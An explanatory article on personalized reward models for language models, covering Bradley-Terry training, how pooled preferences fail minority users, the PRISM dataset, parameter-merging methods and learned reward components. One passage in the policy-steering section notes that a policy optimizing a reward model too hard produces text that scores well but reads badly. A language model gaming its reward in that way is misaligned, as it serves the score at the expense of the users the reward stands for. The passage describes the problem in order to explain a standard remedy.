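# Personalized reward models for language models: learning, testing and judging what individual users prefer

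## Why a single reward model fails users who disagree

A reward model gives a language model's response a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer it. Developers use the score to train the language model to produce responses people like better. This method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became standard after OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT in 2022.

Developers usually train one reward model on the pooled choices of many people. This global reward model gives a response the same score whoever reads it. A personalized reward model also takes information about the user as input, so its score depends on who the response is for. Whether that input is useful depends on how pooling affects the scores when people disagree, and on how much real users disagree.

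### From choices to a reward

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each of which records two responses to one prompt and which one a user chose. Suppose someone asks how vaccines work, reads a two-sentence answer and a page-long one, and picks the short one. The record contains the prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻, but not the reason for the choice. The user may have liked what the answer said or only how it looked on the page. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of preference attribution.

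To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Under this rule the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change it.

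Training usually starts from an existing language model, altered to output a single number, and adjusts it to lower the average over all pairs of the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 3 and rises to 3.05 when it is lower by 3, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. To test the reward model, developers keep some pairs out of training and measure reward accuracy, the share of these held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher (random guessing would average 50%).

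### Steering the policy

The language model that writes the responses is the policy. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, the policy writes several responses to each practice prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward models are imperfect, and a policy that chases the score too hard ends up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the policy's starting point, the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the best policy under that penalty:

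π*(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The policy's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. The policy stays close to the reference model when β is large, but as β shrinks, the reward comes to determine almost entirely which responses are likely.

Direct preference optimization reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and Z(x) cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry rule gives a loss that developers can use to train the policy directly on pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. The method does avoid it, but still relies on the Bradley-Terry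 assumption and retains any effects of pooling the data.

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without changing the policy's parameters. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring response.

### Sixty users against forty

Suppose 100 users ask the same question and see the same two answers, one short and one long. Sixty choose the short answer and forty the long one. Write g for the reward of the short answer minus the reward of the long one. The pooled loss is

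−[0.6 · log σ(g) + 0.4 · log σ(−g)]

and it is lowest where σ(g) = 0.6, which means g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The short answer's lead of 0.41 accurately describes the users as a group, but optimizing against it causes harm. Best-of-N sampling keeps the higher-scoring answer, whether it leads by 0.41 or by 10. With reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on β, because the formula multiplies the odds of the short answer by e^(0.41/β). If the reference model writes each answer half the time, the trained policy writes the short one 60% of the time at β = 1, 98% at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.05. As β approaches 0, all hundred users get the short answer every time, including the forty who rejected it.

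A policy that chose at random, writing short answers 60% of the time and long ones otherwise, would give the right length for 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of requests, compared with 60% for one that always wrote short answers. So the majority answer is the best a policy can do when it knows nothing about the user. More votes of the same kind would make the 0.41 estimate more precise, but the forty would still get answers of the wrong length.

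Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the same split between preferring direct answers and preferring carefully qualified ones, and points out that the losses add up for a user who is in the minority on several qualities. If users split 60/40 on each of three independent qualities, only about 22 in 100 are in the majority on all three, so most users lose on at least one.

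An even split produces a different failure. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half the users prefer a formal answer and half a casual one. The two answers then get equal rewards, as they would if no user had a preference. Similarly, a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of short answers could come from sixty users who always prefer short answers and forty who always prefer long ones, or from a hundred identical users who each pick the short answer six times in ten. The pooled data look the same in both cases, but personalization could satisfy everyone in the first population and would achieve nothing in the second.

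### When the reason for disagreement is hidden

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell generalized this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In a pooled dataset, this includes the person's identity, the instructions they were following, and passing lapses of judgement.

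They then proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. It doesn't measure how strong those preferences are.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is a nuisance to 80 customers in 100, with a value of −1 to each, and has a value of 10 to each of the other 20. Mentioning the grant then has a net value of 120, but responses that mention it lose 80 comparisons in 100, so the trained chatbot stops mentioning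 it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic procedure using only anonymous comparisons can always rank responses correctly by their average benefit to users. A reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks responses correctly when hidden differences between users act as the same kind of random noise on every response. It can rank them incorrectly when some responses divide people more than others, and these divisive responses are the ones for which personalization would matter.

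Distributional preference learning is a partial remedy that gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and another estimates a probability for each of a fixed set of scores. A wide distribution indicates that the people choosing between responses disagree about that response or have conflicting instructions. The method also uses the distributions to compute r², the share of all variation in score that the visible text accounts for.

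The test used a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers withheld the label showing which criterion applied. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness half alone, and 0.53 on the two together. The hidden label also affected safety. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Ranking responses by the low end of the ladder version's predicted range of scores cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

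That experiment used two sets of instructions and no individual users. The method also only detects disagreement. A developer learns that people disagree about a response but not which users hold which view, and everyone still gets the same answer. Later work has mostly tried to give the reward model the missing context, for instance by learning a set of reward components that all users share and how much weight each user gives to each component.

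### How far real users differ

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. Its leaderboard ranks the models by pooling the votes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) asked how well this pooled ranking describes individual voters. They selected the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times from a dataset of 13,383, and ranked the models separately for each using only that user's votes. They made one set of rankings with Bradley-Terry strengths and another with Elo ratings, the chess system that updates a player's rating after every game. They then computed the rank correlation between each personal ranking and the pooled one, including only models the user had seen.

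| | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the pooled ranking | 0.043 | 0.432 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.009 to 0.095 | 0.387 to 0.478 |
| Range across users | −0.547 to 0.747 | −0.317 to 0.903 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

On the Bradley-Terry measure, 66 of the 115 users (57%) had a near-zero or negative correlation (below 0.1). On Elo, 80 of the 115 had one below 0.5.

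The Elo and Bradley-Terry columns are based on the same votes, so the tenfold difference between them comes from how the two methods calculate ratings. Gârbacea and her co-authors attribute it to Bradley-Terry being more sensitive to individual taste, but noise explains it at least as well. Twenty models make 190 possible pairings, and the average user in the study had asked only 59 distinct questions. Under Bradley-Terry, a model that won its only two contests has no finite maximum-likelihood strength. Elo starts every model at 1000 and moves it by at most 32 points a vote, which limits the effect of chance results. With so few votes, even a user whose taste matched the crowd's exactly could show a low correlation.

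The rankings also reflect subject matter, since a programmer and a novelist may favour different models because they ask for different things. The same study found that a user's topics and writing style predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average ranking did (12% less for Bradley-Terry). The differences between users are therefore probably partly systematic, though the study tested this on only 18 users and used the same users to select the prediction model. The pooled ranking is a weak guide to an individual's preferences, but very likely not as weak as the figure of 0.04 suggests.

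In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of 60 everyday prompts to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, each with four answers: two that leaned opposite ways on a known division of values (such as traditional versus secular), one that was balanced, and one that was a language model's default. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly to each side. Each person saw only a handful of prompts on any one division, so part of the spread is chance. The 21 language models tested varied far less. Their English answers clustered on the secular, self-expressive side and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

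When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, in 60 to 80% of cases none of them leaned towards traditional values, or towards values that stress economic and physical security. Users who would have preferred such an answer couldn't choose one, and a reward model can't learn a preference that no pair in its data reveals. Zhang and colleagues therefore instructed a model to write four answers with different values, and used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

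Some apparent disagreement between users comes from individuals answering inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it allows a rough estimate. If a person has a fixed probability of choosing each response and answers independently each time, 68% agreement means that even a perfect model of that person would predict at most about 80% of their choices. Dropping a few careless participants would not remove the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency in ratings of harmful content varied by degree from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

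### The PRISM dataset

Research on individual users often uses the PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. According to *PEARL* (2026), researchers still use PRISM because it is the only public dataset that combines lasting user identifiers, a profile of each user, numerical ratings, and several responses to the same prompt.

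Participants first filled in a survey that asked for demographics, a short description of their values, an instruction in their own words on how an AI should behave, and ratings of how much qualities such as factuality or creativity matter. They then had six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn.

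In the US sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time. Preferences also differed among people who had opened with nearly the same question, such as whether God exists. *PEARL* reports that, for every model, users' average ratings had a standard deviation above 13 points, though some of that spread must reflect generous and strict raters using the slider differently.

Preference pairs come from comparing the ratings within a turn, so four answers yield six pairs and two answers yield one. Ryan and colleagues dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings, pairs that were too easy to predict, and prompts where personal taste seemed irrelevant. That left 723 users with a median of 22 pairs each. Reward accuracy measured on 20 pairs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so researchers can draw some conclusions about the average user but hardly any about a particular one.

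PRISM has other limits. Its participants all speak English, and they skew white, Western and educated. The researchers told every model to keep its answers to 50 words or fewer, so users had little chance to disagree about length. There is also some doubt whether the data can support personalization. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a separate term for each user on both PRISM and Community Alignment and found no reliable gain in reward accuracy over one shared reward. The same method did recover artificial individual preferences that they added to the PRISM data. They do not conclude that individual preferences are absent; the method could have missed weaker ones or ones of a different form.

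### What a system may know about a user

A system that personalizes has to draw on some evidence about the person, and the kinds differ in what they cost and how far they can be trusted:

- An identifier only links a user's records together. It says nothing until choices accumulate under it.
- Demographics, such as age, country or religion, are cheap to ask for and describe a group the user belongs to.
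- Past choices, usually in the form of preference pairs, are the most direct evidence of taste. They are scarce and come without reasons.
- Conversation history shows what the user asks about and how the user writes, and builds up without any extra effort.
- Stated wishes, such as "keep it brief", are explicit, but people do not always choose in line with them. In PRISM the qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. *Drift* (2025) makes a similar point about PRISM's written profiles, which need not match the tastes that guided the ratings.

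Which of these a system can use depends on whether the user contributed preference pairs to the training data. If so, the user is "seen", and the reward model can store something learned about that person. For an unseen user, the system has only a few preference pairs or other evidence. Nearly everyone who signs up for a deployed product is unseen at first, so accuracy on unseen users is more informative than accuracy on seen users.

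Asking real users to choose between responses is slow and expensive, so many studies use a judge model instead. This is a language model that rates or compares responses, and researchers need to test separately how well it agrees with real users.

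## Splitting preferences into named dimensions

The most direct way to act on a person's stated wishes is to name the qualities on which users differ, train a reward for each one, and let each user decide how much each quality matters. If r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for n preference dimensions, the reward for one user is a weighted sum:

r_user(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + … + wₙ · rₙ(x, y)

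The weights w₁ to wₙ form the user vector, the numbers that represent a user in the reward model. In the earlier example of sixty users who wanted short answers and forty who wanted long ones, a single reward for brevity would be enough, with a weight of +1 for the sixty and −1 for the forty. Because users set the weights themselves, the system can serve a new user without any preference pairs from them.

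### One policy for each wish

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, built such a system around three dimensions, each with two opposed poles.

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A child in elementary school could follow it | Only a PhD student in the field could follow it |
| Informativeness | Concise | Very informative, with full background |
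| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

A simulated user wants one pole from each dimension, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of user.

To build the training data, Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from a public dataset and had a language model, Tulu-30B, write pairs of responses that both aimed at the same pole. GPT-4, rather than a person, then picked the response in each pair that fitted the pole better.

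Such a pair records only a fine distinction, since both responses try to satisfy the same wish. Reward models trained on these pairs alone proved less robust in reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues therefore added a neutral response and a negative one, which goes against the wish, and trained on four comparisons per prompt:

- the positive response that GPT-4 picked, over the other positive response
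- a positive response over the neutral one
- a positive response over the negative one
- the neutral response over the negative one

Next they trained six policies, one per pole. All six started from the same smaller model, Tulu-7B, and each learned to maximize only its own reward. When a user asks for, say, simple, informative and friendly answers, the system takes the three matching policies and averages their parameters, number by number:

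θ_user = w₁ · θ_simple + w₂ · θ_informative + w₃ · θ_friendly, where the weights sum to 1

The result is one model of ordinary size that runs as fast as any of the six. Researchers call this parameter merging and informally call the merged model a "soup".

### Training on every combination

Jang and colleagues compared this with Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), which trains a single policy on all eight combinations. Each training prompt carries three instructions, one per dimension. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it once for each instruction, and the algorithm trains the policy on the average of the three scores. After training, the user's preferences go into the prompt.

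With n dimensions of two poles each, there are 2n poles but 2ⁿ combinations. Three dimensions give 6 policies for Personalized Soups and 8 combinations for Prompted-MORL, while ten give 20 and 1,024. The amount of training therefore grows linearly with the number of dimensions for Personalized Soups, but exponentially for Prompted-MORL if its policy has to be trained on every combination. Jang and colleagues trained it on all of them and did not test whether a sample would be enough. The exponential figure is probably too pessimistic, because language models can often follow combinations of instructions that did not appear in training.

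Although training compute grows linearly with the number of policies, merging more of them may weaken each preference's effect on the response. Each policy is the shared starting model plus a change, θ₀ + Δ. Merging three policies with equal weights gives θ₀ plus a third of each change, and merging ten would give θ₀ plus a tenth of each. Jang and colleagues merged at most three policies at once.

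Separate policies are most useful when a developer wants to add a preference later. Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They had to retrain Prompted-MORL on all 16, whereas Personalized Soups needed only two new policies. GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups in 59% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, but no people judged this test.

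### What GPT-4 and people preferred

The main evaluation used 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request to explain the disease sarcoidosis, with any hint of a personal preference edited out. For each of the eight simulated users, a judge compared two methods' responses on each of the three dimensions. The method that won on more dimensions won the comparison. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won, excluding ties.

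Both GPT-4 and a group of 24 crowdworkers judged every pair of methods. The crowdworkers' verdicts are in the table captioned "Pairwise win rate (%) across all methods through Human Evaluation". The first two columns below give each method's average win rate against the other five. The last two give the win rate of Personalized Soups against that method.

| Method | Average, GPT-4 | Average, people | Soups against it, GPT-4 | Soups against it, people |
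|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, told nothing about the user | 44.0% | 42.4% | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with one global reward | 43.6% | 46.7% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Base model with the wishes in its prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Multi-task training | 53.0% | 52.2% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% | | |

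(Multi-task training teaches the base model to imitate the responses GPT-4 had picked, each with its instruction attached.)

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first and human judges ranked Prompted-MORL first, but both direct comparisons between the two methods were close. Human judges gave Prompted-MORL 86 wins, 67 losses and 87 ties. A fair coin would split the wins and losses at least that unevenly about one time in seven. GPT-4 favored Personalized Soups 174 to 154, a split even more likely to occur by chance.

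The human averages are also uncertain. The counts in the paper's appendix do not match the percentages in the main table for 10 of the 15 pairings. Using the appendix counts, the averages are 57.5% for multi-task training, 57.2% for Prompted-MORL and 54.2% for Personalized Soups. Personalized Soups trails Prompted-MORL on either set of figures, but multi-task training, which is simple imitation, may do as well as both. Of the five human comparisons involving Personalized Soups, only its win over the base model (105 to 67) is clearly more than chance.

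Jang and colleagues used the same 50 prompts to decide which version of each policy to keep, which may overstate how well the policies they trained with reinforcement learning performed. The crowdworkers also judged on behalf of invented users, so the experiment measured whether responses were concise or friendly as requested, not whether people preferred answers fitted to their own taste.

When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness without considering users' wishes, the policy trained on one global reward ranked first. The merged policies did about as well as the base model, and the base model did much worse with users' wishes in its prompt.

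### When averaging misses the best compromise

The formula for the best policy in the previous section also gives the target for a merged policy. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for two rewards, and the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to 1, the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards is proportional to π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂. Averaging the two policies' parameters doesn't generally produce this product, because a network's output probabilities are not a simple function of its parameters.

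Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small example of what can go wrong. Suppose a model has just two parameters, a and b, and the two rewards are

r₁ = −(a − 1)² − (b − 1)² and r₂ = −(a − 3)² − 4(b + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). A user who cares equally about both gets the average of those points, (2, 0), where the mean reward is −3.5. The mean reward is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. The second reward falls four times as steeply as the first when b moves away from its best value, so a good compromise lies nearer the second peak, but averaging the points weights both peaks equally.

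Their remedy is to train each policy on a blend in which one reward dominates. With 60/40 blends in the example, the average comes to about (2, −0.58). Xie and colleagues compared the method with Rewarded Soups, an earlier method that averages policies each trained on a single reward. They measured hypervolume, the area of reward combinations that a set of merged policies can match or beat. It rose from 1.06 with Rewarded Soups to 1.24 with their method for a chatbot balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for a summarizer balancing faithfulness against general appeal. Reward models and GPT-4 supplied the scores, with no human evaluation.

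Averaging seems to work only while the policies remain similar. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that large differences between the specialized policies can leave the merged one poor at everything. *LEMUR* (2026) averaged two policies in a simulated control task and got no adequate compromise, even though the policies shared a starting point and their rewards differed only in a 60/40 weighting. These policies were not fine-tuned language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about averaging language models.

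Sample answers from Jang and colleagues show how dimensions can interfere with one another. They asked merged policies whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The policy meant to be simple, informative and sarcastic answered in 23 words, while the one meant to be expert, concise and sassy used nearly 100 and was not noticeably sassy. Some combinations also changed the factual content of the answer. The simple, concise and sassy policy denied that a banana is a fruit.

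Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, put a mathematical limit on the loss from mixing. They too train one policy per named dimension, but can combine either the parameters or the scores that each policy gives to the possible next words. Assuming that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features, they proved an upper bound on how far the mixture falls short of a policy trained for that user alone. The bound has three parts:

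- how badly the specialized policies, in any combination, can reproduce the user's ideal policy
- the mismatch between the user's true weights and the weights in the mixture
- a penalty for negative weights in the mixture

The first part disappears if the named dimensions cover everything the user cares about. The other two can remain, so the theorem does not guarantee a perfect match even then.

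### Choosing the dimensions from data

Jang and colleagues picked their three dimensions by hand, and other researchers have reused them. *FaST* (2025) based the user preferences in one of its datasets on the same three. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) used the eight simulated users to compare personalization methods, and *PersonaVLM* (2026) took 1,800 test cases from the data, 600 for each dimension. A method can do well on all of these tests and still miss preferences outside the original three dimensions.

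Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, a benchmark for personalizing style, used a statistical procedure to choose dimensions. They ran it once on traits of users' prompts and once on qualities of responses:

1. Language models proposed candidates, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and anything unrelated to style. They kept 97 prompt traits, such as "anxious", and 112 response qualities, such as "persuasive".
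2. A judge model scored 10,000 prompts and 10,000 responses from a public dataset on every candidate.
3. The researchers dropped each candidate whose scores had an entropy below 1.5 bits. Entropy measures how spread out the scores are. It is 0 if every text gets the same score and about 3.3 bits if ten possible scores are equally common. This left 67 prompt traits and 88 response qualities.
4. Parallel analysis set the maximum number of dimensions. Candidates whose scores rise and fall together form a component, and an eigenvalue measures how much of the variation that component accounts for. The researchers generated 100 random datasets of the same size and counted only components whose eigenvalues exceeded the 95th percentile of the random ones. The count was 10 for prompts, explaining 63.2% of the variance, and 12 for responses, explaining 61.9%.
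5. Principal component analysis extracted the components, and a Varimax rotation turned them so that each depended strongly on a few candidates and weakly on the rest. The researchers kept ten components for prompts and ten for responses, and used the candidate most closely tied to each one as its name.

One response component, for example, combined "elaborate", "verbose" and "depth-oriented", with "terse" at the opposite end, and became the single dimension "elaborate". The other nine dimensions were "emotionally neutral", "casual", "prescriptive", "gentle", "acknowledges uncertainty", "persuasive", "assumes no prior knowledge", "collaborative" and "presents multiple perspectives". Several resemble the expertise, informativeness and style dimensions of Jang and colleagues. Jang and colleagues' list has no counterpart to acknowledging uncertainty or presenting multiple perspectives, although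 users could easily disagree about both.

The procedure removes redundant names, but it explains variance in how a judge model scored texts, which differs from variance in what users want. If responses varied widely in politeness but every user preferred the polite ones, politeness would be useless for personalization. The entropy filter can make the opposite mistake and drop a quality that some users would like because models almost never display it. Zhang and colleagues found that language models rarely write answers leaning towards traditional values, which suggests that such qualities exist. The components also leave out more than a third of the variance, and representing each component with one named quality loses some more. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that a list fixed in advance restricts what the system can express, but they accept this because judging one narrow quality at a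 time helps them control judge bias.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Even a complete list of dimensions may not be enough if a user's weights change between requests. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a user, Alice, who asks the same medical question twice. She wants precise technical terms when she is studying for an exam, and plain language when she is having a medical emergency. A permanent setting for technical level would be wrong on one of the two occasions.

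They therefore define preferences separately for each user and each question. Only some qualities are relevant to a given question. Each relevant quality j has a preferred value vⱼ, such as "little jargon", and a weight wⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. The score of a response y is

PrefAlign(y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · gⱼ(y, vⱼ)

where gⱼ is a judge model's rating of how well the response meets the preferred value.

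To test whether models can find out such preferences, Li and colleagues took problems from ten existing tests of mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning. They combined these with 100 invented personas to make 10,000 scenarios. Each of 21 models answered under three conditions:

- a baseline, with no information about the user
- discovery, in which the model could question a simulated user for up to five turns before answering
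- an oracle condition, in which the model received the full list of preferences

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), the answers a model gave after asking questions matched the user's preferences less well than its baseline answers did. Some of these deficits were tiny, but the largest was half as large as the same model's gain from receiving the full list. Models asked an average of about 1.5 questions, and those that asked more tended to do better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rate may not hold for current ones.

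Personalization also lowered accuracy, from 65.2% at baseline to 61.8% with the full list and 60.1% after questioning. The loss with the full list matters most here because the model had nothing left to discover. That loss was concentrated in mathematics and logic, while accuracy on some social reasoning tests rose.

*PrefDisco* shows that models struggle when preferences vary by question, but not how much real people's preferences vary. Li and colleagues built the variation into their simulated users by having language models choose which qualities mattered for each problem. In a check on 20 scenarios, those choices agreed with the majority of three human annotators 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The example of Alice is plausible, but measuring how often such cases occur would require data on the same people's choices across many kinds of task.

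### Named controls in a current assistant

A user can read a named dimension and correct it. Someone who finds an assistant gushing can turn down its warmth, but couldn't if the system stored their taste as unnamed numbers. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has offered such controls since 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). The help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can ask for more or less of each or leave it at the default. OpenAI's help pages do not explain how the controls work, and instructions added to the prompt could produce the same behaviour without a reward for each control.

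The details of these controls reflect the problems above. The description of the lower warmth setting specifies that responses should keep the same length and completeness, which guards against a cooler tone also shortening the answer. ChatGPT also has broader styles such as Friendly and Professional, and OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* explains that they do not apply to every task. A user who chooses Friendly and asks for Python code gets ordinary code. Saved memories and instructions in the conversation can also override the chosen style.

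Anthropic has moved away from a fixed menu of styles for its assistant, Claude. *Styles are moving to skills* announces the removal of the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles. Users can keep their own styles as "skills", which they call up with a command, or describe the tone and format they want in general instructions. Free text lets people ask for a quality that no developer thought to list, but what they ask for may still differ from what they later choose, as the PRISM survey suggests.

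## Learning shared reward components and a weight for each user

Reward factorization infers what people want from their choices, so nobody has to name the qualities in advance. It keeps the weighted sum of the previous section, but learns the qualities themselves from data:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of scores for the response, called components, and the user vector w_u holds one weight per component. A neural network trained on all users' choices computes the components. Only the user vector, usually no more than a few dozen numbers, is specific to each user.

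### Fitting the weights to one person's choices

Suppose there are two components, and response P scores (2, 0) and response Q scores (0, 2). For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the reward is 1.6 for P and 0.4 for Q. The gap is 1.2, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a 77% chance that this user prefers P. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the gap is −1.2 and the chance is 23%.

A new user might start at (0.5, 0.5), where the predicted chance is 50%. If they pick P, the fitting procedure shifts the weights in the direction that makes this choice more likely:

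(1 − predicted chance of the choice) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

This comes to 0.5 × (2, −2) = (1, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.6, 0.4) and the predicted chance of choosing P rises to 60%. If the user then picks Q from a pair with the same scores, the weights move to (0.48, 0.52). The second step is larger because the predicted chance of that choice was only 40%.

Repeating such steps until the loss stops falling is risky when there is little data. Suppose the user has made a single choice, P. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, the best fit is (1, 0), which treats the user as caring only about the first component. Without that restriction, the weights grow without limit. Adding a penalty of ½(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss stops them at about (0.37, −0.37), which gives P an 81% chance of being chosen.

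Some choices give no evidence of how a user divides weight between the reward components. For example, if one response scores (2, 2) and the other (0, 0), their weighted scores differ by 2 for every user whose weights sum to 1.

### Learning the components from everyone's choices

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows from collaborative ranking, a technique used in recommender systems. Every user's reward for every response can be written in a table with a row for each user and a column for each response. Almost all of the entries are unknown. But if the table has low rank, meaning that each row is a mixture of the same few rows, a small number of choices from each user can be enough to fill it in.

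Language models can write far too many responses to list in a table, so LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) replaces the columns with a function that computes the component scores of any response. In the experiments, an existing reward model supplied an embedding of each response, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. Bose and colleagues trained only a linear map from the embedding to the component scores.

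Training adjusts this map and all the user vectors together to lower the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged within each user so that the most active people don't dominate. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so each component is like an extreme user, and real users are blends of these extremes. For an unseen user, the system freezes the components and fits only the weights. On PRISM, with 643 users for training and 643 unseen ones, Bose and colleagues report a reward accuracy of 71.0% on unseen users, compared with 61.0% for a global reward model. They fitted the weights with fewer than four examples per unseen user.

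*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that uses the same formula but allows negative weights. A single length component can then serve both people who prefer long responses and people who prefer short ones, whereas convex weights require two components. Training is difficult because the loss depends on the product of two unknowns, the weights and the components, and different random starting points gave models of very uneven quality. PReF instead gets its initial weights and components by applying singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the closest low-rank table, to the table of observed choices. Ordinary training then refines them, with a penalty on large weights.

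PReF also selects the questions for a new user. For a candidate pair, let z be the difference between the two responses' component scores. The uncertainty about that pair is proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H accumulates information from earlier answers. After one choice between P and Q, with the same penalty as in the example above, H is about 2.2 in the direction (1, −1) and still 1 in the direction (1, 1), so the next pair should contain one response that scores higher on both components. With convex weights, that pair was uninformative. PReF generates two responses that differ in the chosen direction, and 15 such questions gave the same accuracy that required more than 40 random questions.

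The method was also tested on 28 volunteers, who each made 30 comparisons. The first 15 were used to fit the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between a default answer from GPT-4o and a version adjusted to their weights, and they preferred the adjusted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The components came from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked on real ones. But the test didn't include answers adjusted to someone else's weights or to the average user's, so volunteers may have preferred the adjusted versions partly for qualities that almost everyone liked.

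Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, arrived at the same formula independently. They tested whether the components have to be learned from data that records who made each choice. Their simulated users each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. After 10 choices from each of 500 unseen users, a model with 32 learned components predicted about 70% of their preferences. Refitting the final layer of a global reward model to each user did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without regard to the user miss what people disagree about. That may be right, but the final layer has about 2,000 weights, and ten choices are too few to fit them well whatever the features are.

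### Components from anonymous choices

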